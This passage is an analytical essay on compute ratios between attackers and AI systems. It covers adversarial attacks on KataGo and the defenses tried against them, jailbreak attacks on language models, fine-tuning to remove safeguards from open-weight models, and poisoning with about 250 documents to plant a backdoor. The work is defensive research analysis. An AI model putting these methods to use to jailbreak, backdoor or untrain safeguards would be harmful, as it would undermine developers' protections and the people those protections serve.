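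Estimates of a victim's compute are less certain when its developer discloses less. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, Epoch AI gives a median estimate of $18 million in compute spending, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about the price of a processor hour, which Epoch puts at $1.50 to $3.00. Epoch describes the model as an exception among its estimates. An attack on it that used $180,000 of compute would have a ratio of 1% at the median and 0.35% to 3.6% across the interval, even if the attacker had recorded every processor hour. If the estimates for two victims were this uncertain, a threefold difference between their ratios would not show which one took more relative effort to attack.

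## Ratios against Go systems trained to resist attack

KataGo's developer had not trained Latest to handle ring attacks. He added a defense in December 2022, soon after the attack became public. Tseng and colleagues tested the defense on two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. They also built two programs they hoped would be harder to beat. The first, v9, is a version of Latest that went through nine rounds of attack and defense. The second replaces KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, which most language models use. New adversaries beat all four programs.

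The table also includes the original attack on Latest and Wang and colleagues' attack on a KataGo network from May 2023. Most of the adversaries had a warm start, so the third column gives the total GPU-days behind each one, followed by the GPU-days from its last stage of training. The compute ratios use the totals.

| Victim | Adversary | GPU-days (last stage) | Compute ratio | Win rate (victim's visits) |
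|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 3,378 (1,155) | 13% | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,861 (1,697) | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,476 (1,098) | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 3,671 (293) | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
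| v9 | a9 | 7,337 (1,005) | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| v9 | Atari | 1,401 (1,237) | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| v9 | Stall | 2,434 (211) | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer | Transformer-specific cyclic | 2,632 (409) | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

These ratios mean little without the visit counts. Tseng and colleagues say in their introduction that a9, trained with 26% of v9's training compute, beats v9 in 90% of games, but a9 wins only 59% at 4,096 visits. The atari and stall adversaries win almost no games at that level, and the gift adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

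The December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to play better than any human, so wins against it at 512 visits are still wins against a superhuman player. However, the adversaries search 600 visits, so they might have won by looking further ahead than a 512-visit victim. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the search of the gift, atari and stall adversaries. With 64 visits, the three still won 55% to 91% of their games, and with no search they won 13% to 29%.

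### Hand-made positions

To defend KataGo, its developer wrote positions by hand in which a ring attack is already under way, and KataGo starts some of its training games from these positions. The share of such games was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring shapes that worked.

According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project site, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games without search against the original cyclic adversary, which the defense was designed to resist. After Wang and colleagues adapted the adversary to this network, the adversary still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

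This attack took more compute than the original one and won a smaller share of games. The original adversary started from random weights and was winning 64.6% of games against Latest after 750 GPU-days. The new adversary could already use the ring trick, but needed another 1,155 GPU-days to win 47% of games against the May 2023 network. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

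Later results count against that, at least for the amount of training KataGo has had. Since the defense began, the December 2023 network had trained on 3.3 times as much data as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network on 4.7 times as much. The extra compute needed to adapt the attack fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then 293, while the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. Both later adversaries started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, so much of the training they needed may already have been done in the first adaptation.

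The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. The resulting gift adversary exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones, but then cannot take one stone back because doing so would recreate an earlier position. This lets a group of the adversary's stones survive when it should have died. KataGo gains nothing from offering the stones, and its network even receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

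*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project site, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It made its first gift, a harmless one, on move 206, revived an entire opposing group on move 344, and lost the game by repeating the mistake on move 366. The team's Go expert copied the trick successfully against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts against it at 256 and 512 visits.

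In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to the training data. The gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero, measured over 200 games against the May 2024 network. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the same network. The big adversary, named for the size of its rings, beat this network after 293 GPU-days of additional training.

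It also beat the older December 2023 network more often than the continuous adversary did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. Its compute ratio against that network is 11%, so the 13% in the table is more than the attack required. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous adversary learned slowly because it trained against a long series of KataGo networks as they came out, and because it had settled on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. The Go expert needed over 20 attempts to reproduce the continuous attack at 512 visits, but beat the same network with a big ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

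In May 2024, the developer also began releasing larger networks with a newer design than the May 2024 network. The team did not attack these larger networks because its modified version of KataGo could not run them without further engineering.

### One attack, three denominators

The attack on the May 2023 network used 13% of the victim's compute, 41% of it, or about 500 times as much, depending on what is counted.

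The 13% is the cumulative ratio:

3,378 / 25,888 = 13%

This figure shows whether someone starting from scratch could beat KataGo with much less compute than it took to train. It is the right one to compare with the 10% for Latest, though the win rate was half as high.

The 41% is a marginal ratio. KataGo had used 23,099 GPU-days when the defense began, so it used 2,789 between then and May 2023. The attacker added 1,155 GPU-days to an existing adversary:

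1,155 / (25,888 − 23,099) = 41%

This ratio compares the compute each side used after the ring attack was known. For every 100 GPU-days that KataGo trained with the defense in place, the attacker used 41 to get back to winning nearly half the games.

Almost all of those 2,789 GPU-days went into ordinary games, which KataGo would have played anyway. If the 0.08% of games that started from ring positions each took as much compute as the average game, the defense itself used about 2.2 GPU-days. The attacker used roughly 500 times that. This ratio is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to include the defense, and it suggests that the defense is well worth the added compute.

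The factor of 500 is rough. Games that begin halfway through are probably shorter, which would mean the defense used even less compute. But if the share of ring games had already reached 0.3%, the factor would be about 140. Neither figure includes the time the developer spent writing positions by hand.

### Where the 8% comes from

The published version of the paper has another figure for this defense. Tseng and colleagues write in the introduction that an attacker could adapt the cyclic adversary with "just 8% of the compute used for the defense", and that doing so raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. They don't show the calculation, but the big adversary's figures match:

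(3,671 − 2,223) / (41,511 − 23,099) = 1,448 / 18,412 = 7.9%

The numerator is the compute added to the original cyclic adversary in two stages, first 1,155 GPU-days and then 293. The denominator is all the compute KataGo used between the start of the defense and May 2024. The same calculation gives 22% for the continuous adversary, so the 8% is unlikely to refer to that adversary. If the 8% refers to the big adversary, the 92% win rate must come from games with less search, because the big adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits is 75%.

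The paper's figure for the training compute of KataGo's May 2024 network looks wrong. The paper reports 41,511 GPU-days, but its formula gives 38,339 for the 4,316,597,426 rows of data it lists. The formula reproduces the totals for the other KataGo networks. With 38,339, the 8% becomes 9.5%, and the big adversary's cumulative ratio rises from 9% to 10%.

The phrase "compute used for the defense" is a larger problem, because the 18,412 GPU-days, like the 2,789 in the previous calculation, consist mostly of ordinary training. Between the two attacks, the marginal ratio fell from 41% to 8% because the KataGo compute in the denominator grew more than sixfold, while the attacker's compute grew by a quarter. The drop therefore means that a long stretch of further training, with ring positions included throughout, added little to the compute the attacker needed, not that attacks came to need a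 fifth as much.

The ratio also depends on when counting starts. If both counts begin in May 2023, with the adversary and the network that existed then, the big adversary's 293 GPU-days are about 2% of the compute KataGo used over the following year. The ratio for this same attack therefore ranges from 2% to 10%, depending on how the compute is counted.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developer gave ring positions a tiny share of training because he did not want to weaken the program's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues were more willing to sacrifice some strength. They started with Latest as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as its opponent. In each round, they trained the victim until its win rate against the current adversary stopped improving. Then they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it until the adversary either won most games at a chosen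 visit count or used up its compute budget.

During the defense half of each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves when playing the adversary, so each of those games supplied half as much data as a self-play game, and about 10% of the training data came from them. In preliminary tests, this was enough for the victim to improve quickly against the adversary without an obvious loss of general strength.

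Each new victim learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating older adversaries, partly because data from earlier rounds stayed in its training set. But the ninth adversary, a9, beat v9 in 59% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Its compute ratio of 26% is hard to interpret because the same compute appears on both sides. To train v9, the team needed the original cyclic adversary and the eight that followed it, a1 to a8, as opponents. Together these took 6,332 GPU-days, which the paper includes in v9's total:

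21,681 (Latest) + 282 (nine rounds of defense) + 6,332 = 28,295 GPU-days

The paper prints 28,296 because of rounding. The adversary a9 was trained from a8, which came from a7, and so on back to the original, so its total includes the same 6,332:

6,332 + 1,005 (the last attack) = 7,337 GPU-days

Each total correctly records the compute that went into its program. A defender who trains against adversaries has to use compute to produce them, and an attacker who builds on a series of earlier attacks has used their compute too. Dividing one total by the other is still misleading, because the compute counted in both pushes the ratio toward 1 as the rounds continue. If the team had run nine more rounds, each using as much compute as its counterpart in the first nine, the ratio would have risen from 26% to 37%. The victim would have appeared more robust even if the eighteenth attack had taken as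 much compute as the ninth.

The paper's round-by-round figures make it possible to separate out the last attack.

| Comparison | GPU-days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All compute behind a9 and v9, as published | 7,337 / 28,296 | 26% |
| The same, without the adversaries in v9's total | 7,337 / 21,963 | 33% |
| The last attack and all compute behind v9 | 1,005 / 28,296 | 3.6% |
| The last attack and all compute added to Latest, including a1 to a8 | 1,005 / 4,391 | 23% |

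The 23% ratio is the most useful for judging how well the nine rounds worked. The team spent 4,391 GPU-days hardening Latest, and someone who had a8 could undo much of that hardening with 1,005 GPU-days. But only the team had a8 at that point. An outside attacker would also have lacked the intermediate victims, v1 to v8, that the earlier adversaries trained against.

The atari and stall adversaries are closer to what an outsider could do, because they trained only against the finished v9. The atari adversary began from the same early version of the cyclic adversary as the gift adversary. After about 500 GPU-days in total, it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat Latest. It did far worse against deeper search. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 94% of games against Latest after 1,206 GPU-days, while the atari adversary won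 only 4% against v9 after 1,401. The stall adversary, which began from the finished cyclic adversary and spends its first few moves passing, did about as badly at 4,096 visits.

The nine rounds made v9 harder for an outsider to attack when v9 searches deeply. They did not remove the weakness, since a9 beats v9 at 4,096 visits despite never training against more than 512. The failure of the other two adversaries doesn't show that outsiders can't find the weakness, since the original adversary also stalled for a while before its breakthrough.

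In the earlier rounds, the adversaries a5, a6 and a8 all did poorly against the victims they had trained on, but a9 then beat v5, v6 and v8. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining the first approach that worked a little. If the project had ended after eight rounds, their poor results could have suggested that all three victims were robust.

### A transformer network

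Latest and the other KataGo networks are convolutional networks. Each layer combines information from neighboring points on the board, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on large rings. A transformer can relate any part of the board to any other within a single layer. If the developer was right, a Go program built on a transformer might not have this weakness.

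Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch in 563 GPU-days. It reached a professional level, winning two of three games against professional players, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. The ring attack still worked at that setting. The transformer misjudged rings even on a small board. In one 11-by-11 position that black should win, its average estimate of white's chance of winning was 79.9% at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

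The 467% ratio for this attack is high mostly because it includes the compute used for the original cyclic adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training compute. Even that share looks high mainly because the transformer had little training. Latest took about 39 times as much compute. If the transformer had taken as much as Latest and the attack had stayed the same, the cumulative ratio would have been 12%.

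Over the range the team tested, the transformer became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as training made it stronger at ordinary Go. A small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison also became more vulnerable as it got stronger, but at a lower level of play. Transformers may therefore be slightly more robust at a given strength.

Another group combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network called ResTNet (2024). According to Tseng and colleagues, it played better than a convolutional network of similar size and made fewer mistakes on a set of ring positions, but still got some wrong. Testing on fixed positions cannot give a compute ratio, because it doesn't require finding a new attack. KataGo also improved on known ring positions, but new adversaries still beat it.

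### The 18-to-1 figure

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Tseng and colleagues used these figures to state that attack took 18 times as much compute as defense.

The multiple depends on which attacks you count. It falls to 15 without a9, which no victim trained against, and rises to 22 if you add the original cyclic adversary, which the first victim trained against. The ratio varied far more between rounds, with the attack taking about 4 times as much compute as the defense in the first round and about 150 times as much in the fourth. The team thinks it could have avoided 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days spent on the fourth attack by starting against the finished victim at very low visits.

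An 18-to-1 ratio favors defenders when the attack is already known. In the fourth round, the victim took 8 GPU-days to learn to resist an adversary that had taken 273 GPU-days of new training. But the victim needs an attack to learn from, and defenders who have to find the attacks themselves must also supply the compute for that. Finding attacks accounted for about 96% of the compute used to turn Latest into v9.

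The main difficulty is that each defense covers little beyond the attack it was trained on. To a human, the ring attacks are nearly the same. An amateur who knows about them can defend against a ring of any size or position by capturing the small group inside it before the adversary captures the ring. The KataGo networks, however, seem to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, although they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

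How much the balance favors attackers depends on how many different attacks they need. Someone who wants a single tournament win, or who can use an attack many times before the developer notices, needs to find only one. If every attack soon becomes public, as these did, someone who wants to keep beating KataGo for years must keep using hundreds of GPU-days to find new ones, while the developer uses far fewer on each repair.

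Methods that find attacks with less compute would help defenders collect more of them, though attackers could use the same methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the compute-intensive search behind the KataGo attack with MADRID, a method that needs no training and looks for situations in which an agent fails. If MADRID worked for Go, it could supply positions like the ones KataGo's developer wrote by hand. An attacker would still have to steer a real game into those positions.

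Tseng and colleagues also suggest a defense in which the victim keeps learning while an adversary trains against it. The ratios for v9 and the other programs all come from attacks on frozen networks, where anything the adversary learns stays useful. If the victim kept changing, some of what the adversary learned could become obsolete before the adversary finished training.

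## Prompt, fine-tuning and poisoning attacks measured against pretraining compute

An attacker can make a language model misbehave without outperforming it at any task. Some attackers word a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing, which is called jailbreaking. Others download a model and train it until it stops refusing, or plant text in a future model's training data. Researchers have measured examples of each, and all used well below 1% of the target's pretraining compute. These ratios alone are weak evidence of how robust the models are, because many attacks would have a tiny ratio against any model with a large enough training run.

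### The compute behind a jailbreak

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured jailbreaks on ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and allowed each attack up to ten queries per request. Another language model (the judge) classified each answer as harmful or not, and the attack on that request stopped at the first answer classified as harmful.

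For each query limit, they calculated the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded (the risk) and the average compute used per request, including requests on which it failed. They call the plot of risk against compute a risk-compute curve. They compare models mainly by the compute needed for 50% risk, which is the average compute at the lowest query limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. If that doesn't happen within ten queries, they record the figure as infinite.

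They ran three attacks:

- The template attack wraps the request in stock disguises.
- The rewriting attack has a second language model rephrase the request after each refusal.
- The gradient attack adds a string of text to the request and uses the victim's weights to work out which changes to the string would make the victim more likely to comply.

Three of the victims are Qwen2.5 models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the family's pretraining dataset as 18 trillion tokens. If every model size was trained on all of them, the 6ND approximation gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOPs for the smallest of the three and 7.6 × 10^23 for the largest. The table shows the compute for 50% risk in trillions of FLOPs, followed in brackets by the compute ratio in units of 10^-10.

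| Victim's parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (3.7) | 15.5 (2.9) | 8.2 (1.5) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (5.4) | 33.9 (1.0) | 13.4 (0.4) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (5.3) | 38.9 (0.5) | 22.8 (0.3) |

Every ratio is below one part in a billion. The gradient attack needs twenty times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against it. If these figures are accurate, though, most of the increase comes from running a larger model, which has 14 times as many parameters and so needs about 14 times as much compute per token. The parameter count cancels in the ratio of attack compute to training compute, which rises by a factor of only 1.4.

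With the template attack, the attacker's compute rises 2.8-fold, while its ratio to the target's training compute falls fivefold. By that ratio, the largest model looks much weaker, although it takes more compute to break.

### How much of the compute belongs to the judge

Both comparisons change once the judge's share is separated out. For each query of the template attack, the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues use adds up two items:

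2 × N_M × L_gen + 2 × N_J × L_J

Here N_M and N_J are the parameter counts of the victim and the judge, L_gen is the number of tokens in the victim's answer, and L_J is the length of the text the judge reads. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per call. One call would then take 29 to 35 trillion FLOPs, which exceeds five of the nine totals in the table.

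The totals must nevertheless include some compute for the judge. The average answer was at most about 320 tokens, which takes the smallest model about 0.3 trillion FLOPs to generate. Ten such answers would take 3.2 trillion, but the reported total is 8.2 trillion. The likely explanation is that the judge processed less text than stated, because the software cut each request to 1,000 characters and each answer to 1,500 before the judge received them. Based on the totals for the models that were easiest to attack, a call to the judge seems to have taken between 4 and 8 trillion FLOPs.

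The judge is the same size for every victim. It accounts for over 90% of the template attack's compute against the smallest model and perhaps 60% against the largest. Excluding the judge's compute, the attacker-to-victim ratio is on the order of 10^-11 for both models and slightly higher for the larger one. The full ratio falls fivefold from the smallest model to the largest because a nearly fixed amount of judging compute is divided by a much larger training run.

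The gradient attack's figures change too. Before Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model, had safety training, the attack reached 50% risk against it with 59.3 trillion FLOPs, so a step against a model of that size takes at most that much on average. If a step against the largest Qwen2.5 model takes about as much, the 399.7 trillion FLOPs the attack used there amount to roughly seven steps. Scaling the per-step estimate down for the smallest model gives about two steps, with more than half of the compute going to the judge.

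Without the judge, the gradient attack's ratio rises three- or fourfold from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model seems to have been harder to break this way, since the attack needed more steps. The face-value ratios don't show this because the judge inflates the smallest model's figure the most.

These estimates are rough, partly because the prompt lengths given in the paper don't fit its totals either. At those lengths, a single gradient step against Tulu3 would take at least 168 trillion FLOPs.

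Whether the judge's compute counts as part of the attacker's depends on the attack. An attacker who wants a single answer can read it and decide whether it is useful, but the rewriting attack uses the judge's verdict to rephrase the request, so it cannot run as designed without a judge.

### Differences between models with the same pretraining

The four Tulu3 models are successive stages in the training of one network, so they share the same pretraining compute. Any difference between their ratios comes from the attack.

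The template attack needed 9.2 trillion FLOPs against the pretrained network and 52.4 trillion after the developers had trained it on example answers. The figure fell to 40.9 trillion after training on preferences between answers, and to 25.7 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The last two stages added training compute but halved the compute needed for a jailbreak. Similarly, the gradient attack never reached 50% risk against the network trained on example answers, but it did against the networks from the last two stages, with a little over 500 trillion FLOPs.

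Safety training also had mixed results. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version trained for safety with reinforcement learning. The safety-trained version took more compute to break by rewriting (44.8 trillion FLOPs instead of 31.3 trillion) and slightly more with templates (24.5 trillion instead of 21.2 trillion). However, the gradient attack reached 50% risk against the safety-trained version with 189 trillion FLOPs, and never reached that level against the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that this is because the safety training used natural-language prompts, while the gradient attack finds strings that look quite different.

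A second test set, JailbreakBench, produced nearly the same ranking of models, though the two sets share some requests. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defense. Adaptive attacks would probably need less compute, so these ratios are also upper bounds.

### Why these ratios are not comparable with 14%

The original KataGo attack's ratio of 14% is about 260 million times the ratio of 5.3 × 10^-10 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, but the two can't be compared directly as measures of how easy each model is to beat. The KataGo figure covers the discovery of a reusable attack, while the jailbreak ratios cover a single use, since Ehghaghi and colleagues ran methods that other people had already found.

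The nearest equivalent in Go is a single game. The cyclic adversary's training games took an average of 190 seconds of V100 time, counting both players, which is about 10^-7 of KataGo's 21,681 GPU-days. On that basis, the gap between the two systems shrinks from a factor of 260 million to about 190.

Nobody seems to have added up the compute used to discover these jailbreak methods. People can write templates by hand, so developing them probably takes mostly working time. The compute used to run a jailbreak, however, can be calculated. Against the largest Qwen2.5 model, an attacker would have to run the gradient attack on about 19 million requests to use as much compute as 1% of pretraining.

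The denominators also differ. KataGo's training compute went into learning to play Go, the skill that the adversary defeats. A chatbot's pretraining compute goes into learning to predict text, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests in later stages that typically use far less compute. A jailbreak ratio therefore compares an attack on refusals with compute that the developer used mostly for something else. Dividing by safety-training compute would better indicate how well that training works, but developers rarely publish the figure.

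### Training the safeguards away

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training. Each token takes as much compute as in pretraining, so fine-tuning the whole model on T tokens has an attacker-to-victim compute ratio of T/D, where D is the number of pretraining tokens.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. At the batch size used in that paper, 300 steps process about 9.8 million tokens, or 0.0018% of the 550 billion tokens used to pretrain its models.

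According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of a safeguard often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers find that the best methods survive only several hundred.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous material by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch this way, and their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over post-training safeguards.

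The size of the attack relative to pretraining depends on the unit:

| Unit | Attack | Original training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Processor-hours | 34 (H200) | 15,632 (H100) | 0.22% |

The processor-hour ratio is four times as high, even though both rows describe the same attack. Two processors running small batches are probably less efficient than the cluster of 128 that trained the model. The 6ND approximation also underestimates the compute for the original training, which used about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory. That raised the training total from 2.3 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^22 FLOPs.

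The filtered models resisted, so 0.055% was not enough compute for the methods tried to succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of tampering might work better, and they found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) later cast doubt on what the resistance measures. Different sets of weights can make a model behave identically but learn at different speeds when trained further. A guarantee based only on what information the model contains would therefore have to hold for the version that learns fastest.

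Rosati and colleagues tested this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Preprocessing that took little compute, and no training or new data, closed most of the gap between the two models or reversed it. If that holds more widely, the number of steps a safeguard withstands depends partly on which equivalent version of the model the attacker starts from, and a ratio based on one version may be far too high. The evidence so far is limited, though. They used only 293 training updates, compared with about 10,000 steps in the original attack, and ran three repetitions. The filtered model also scored somewhat lower than the unfiltered one on questions kept out of the fine-tuning data.

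Attackers who only want to stop a model from refusing may not need to fine-tune it, since *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that attacks that don't compute gradients are efficient and likely to be tried first.

Compute was a small part of the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. At $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour, the range Epoch AI assumed for Hailuo 02, the attack's 34 processor-hours would cost about $50 to $100. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The datasets and tests behind their experiment reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and they estimate that an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. A $476,000 compute contract covered all of the project's pretraining runs. Even $20,000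 of data would be about 4% of that amount, compared with a compute ratio of 0.055%.

The most compute-intensive version of the filter used 2.62 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.83% of the model's training compute. That is roughly 15 to 20 times as much as the fine-tuning attack the filter withstood. Filtering adds little to a training run, but a developer has to do it before pretraining, while an attacker can start fine-tuning at any time after release and keep going.

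### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. The aim is often a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning becomes harder as training runs grow, because the same percentage means more documents.

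*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model also trained on 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

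The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual number of tokens, to vary the amount of data independently of model size. The number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the data. They found the same result with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned finished models and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

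The "near-constant" threshold may still have grown somewhat. The pretraining experiments tried only three quantities, so they place the threshold only somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. It could have risen undetected by up to a factor of 2.5 while the training data grew about 22-fold, but it clearly did not grow in proportion to the data.

The study does not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot, because Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach. More complex backdoors might need more documents, and the number might then depend on the model's size.

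It is not obvious what counts as the attacker's compute here. Writing 250 documents uses almost no compute. The developer supplies the compute that turns them into a backdoor, by training on them with the rest of the data. The 0.00016% is therefore the share of the victim's training compute that goes into learning the attack.

### When the attack's cost stays the same

If an attack takes a fixed amount of compute K whatever the victim, its ratio is

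R = K / C_V

and falls in proportion as the victim's training compute grows. An attack that takes 10^15 FLOPs has a ratio of 10^-8 against a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs and 10^-11 against one trained with 10^26. The ratio is a thousand times lower, but the larger model is no easier to break.

In the poisoning experiments, which come close to this case, the number of documents that worked did not change across four model sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute for a model with N parameters is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², which rises about 470-fold over that range. If preparing the 250 documents always takes the same small amount of compute, the attacker's ratio falls 470-fold. The poisoned share of the training data falls only 22-fold, because the developer uses more compute to train on each document as the model grows.

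Souly and colleagues also conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, but their reason is that a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. This would hold even if every model were equally easy to poison once the documents were in its training data.

Jailbreaks can behave in the same way when the attacker does the computing on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and additional compute soon stopped helping. The compute needed to find the strings depends on the small model, so the ratio would fall as the target's training compute grew. A larger target might also resist more of the strings, in which case the ratio should be stated for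 a lower success rate.

Other attacks need compute that grows with the victim's training compute, but more slowly. Suppose a developer increases training compute 100-fold by using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. If an attack's compute is fixed, its ratio falls 100-fold. If the attack instead involves running the victim on a fixed number of tokens, its compute rises tenfold with the parameter count, and its ratio falls tenfold. The ratio then makes the larger model look ten times easier to break, even though breaking it takes ten times as much compute. The ratio stays level only if the attack's compute also rises 100-fold. In general, if the attack's compute grows as C_V^a, where C_V is the victim's training compute, the ratio changes as C_V^(a − 1), so for any a between 0 and 1 the attack's compute rises while the ratio falls.

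Fine-tuning follows the middle case. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the 550 billion in the target's short pretraining run. Against a model of the same size trained on 18 trillion tokens, the number the Qwen2.5 developers report, the same attack would be 0.0017%. The attacker's compute would be the same, and readers could not tell from the ratio alone whether the longer training had made the model's safeguards any easier to remove.

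Comparing ratios across models requires the attacker's absolute compute for each model. Across the later Tulu3 stages, the template attack's compute fell from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion FLOPs while pretraining compute stayed the same, so the lower ratio reflects a model that had become easier to jailbreak.

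## Whether cheap attacks on expensive systems are a general pattern

The attacks on KataGo and on language models suggest a broader claim: an attacker can generally beat an expensive AI system for a small share of what the system took to train. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Known attacks used a small share of the compute that trained their victims.
2. These shares measure comparable things.
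3. The systems that researchers have attacked are representative of expensive AI systems.

The claim can't hold for every system, since a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly never loses, however much compute an attacker uses. Any complex system probably has some flaws, so the claim depends on how much compute it takes to find one in a typical expensive system. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because Go is too complex for a program to play perfectly. But they thought these might be hard to find, because a program that plays itself millions of times tends to come across the easy exploits and learn to resist them.

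### Whether 14% is cheap

When the ring attack became public, some readers objected that 7% to 14% of KataGo's training compute is a lot of compute. A training run much like KataGo's own had found the winning strategy, and people then carried it out. On this view, the attack resembles computer-aided preparation in chess. A challenger might use a computer to find a refutation of one of the world champion's favorite openings, memorize it and win, but few people would conclude that the champion is easy to beat.

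The comparison with opening preparation fails in two ways. First, a challenger with a prepared opening must still be a very strong player to win the rest of the game, but the cyclic adversary beats KataGo even though it loses to amateurs. It would be very surprising if a world chess champion had a flaw that let a beginner win 97% of their games. Second, opening preparation stops working once the opponent chooses a different opening. The Go expert on Wang's team learned a general pattern that he could use repeatedly, and other players have used it against programs that the adversary never trained on.

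These replies show that the flaw is real and that people can reuse it, but not that finding it took little compute, and the objection is right on that point. A low percentage isn't remarkable in itself, since KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about 1.9% of ELF's training compute just by learning more efficiently.

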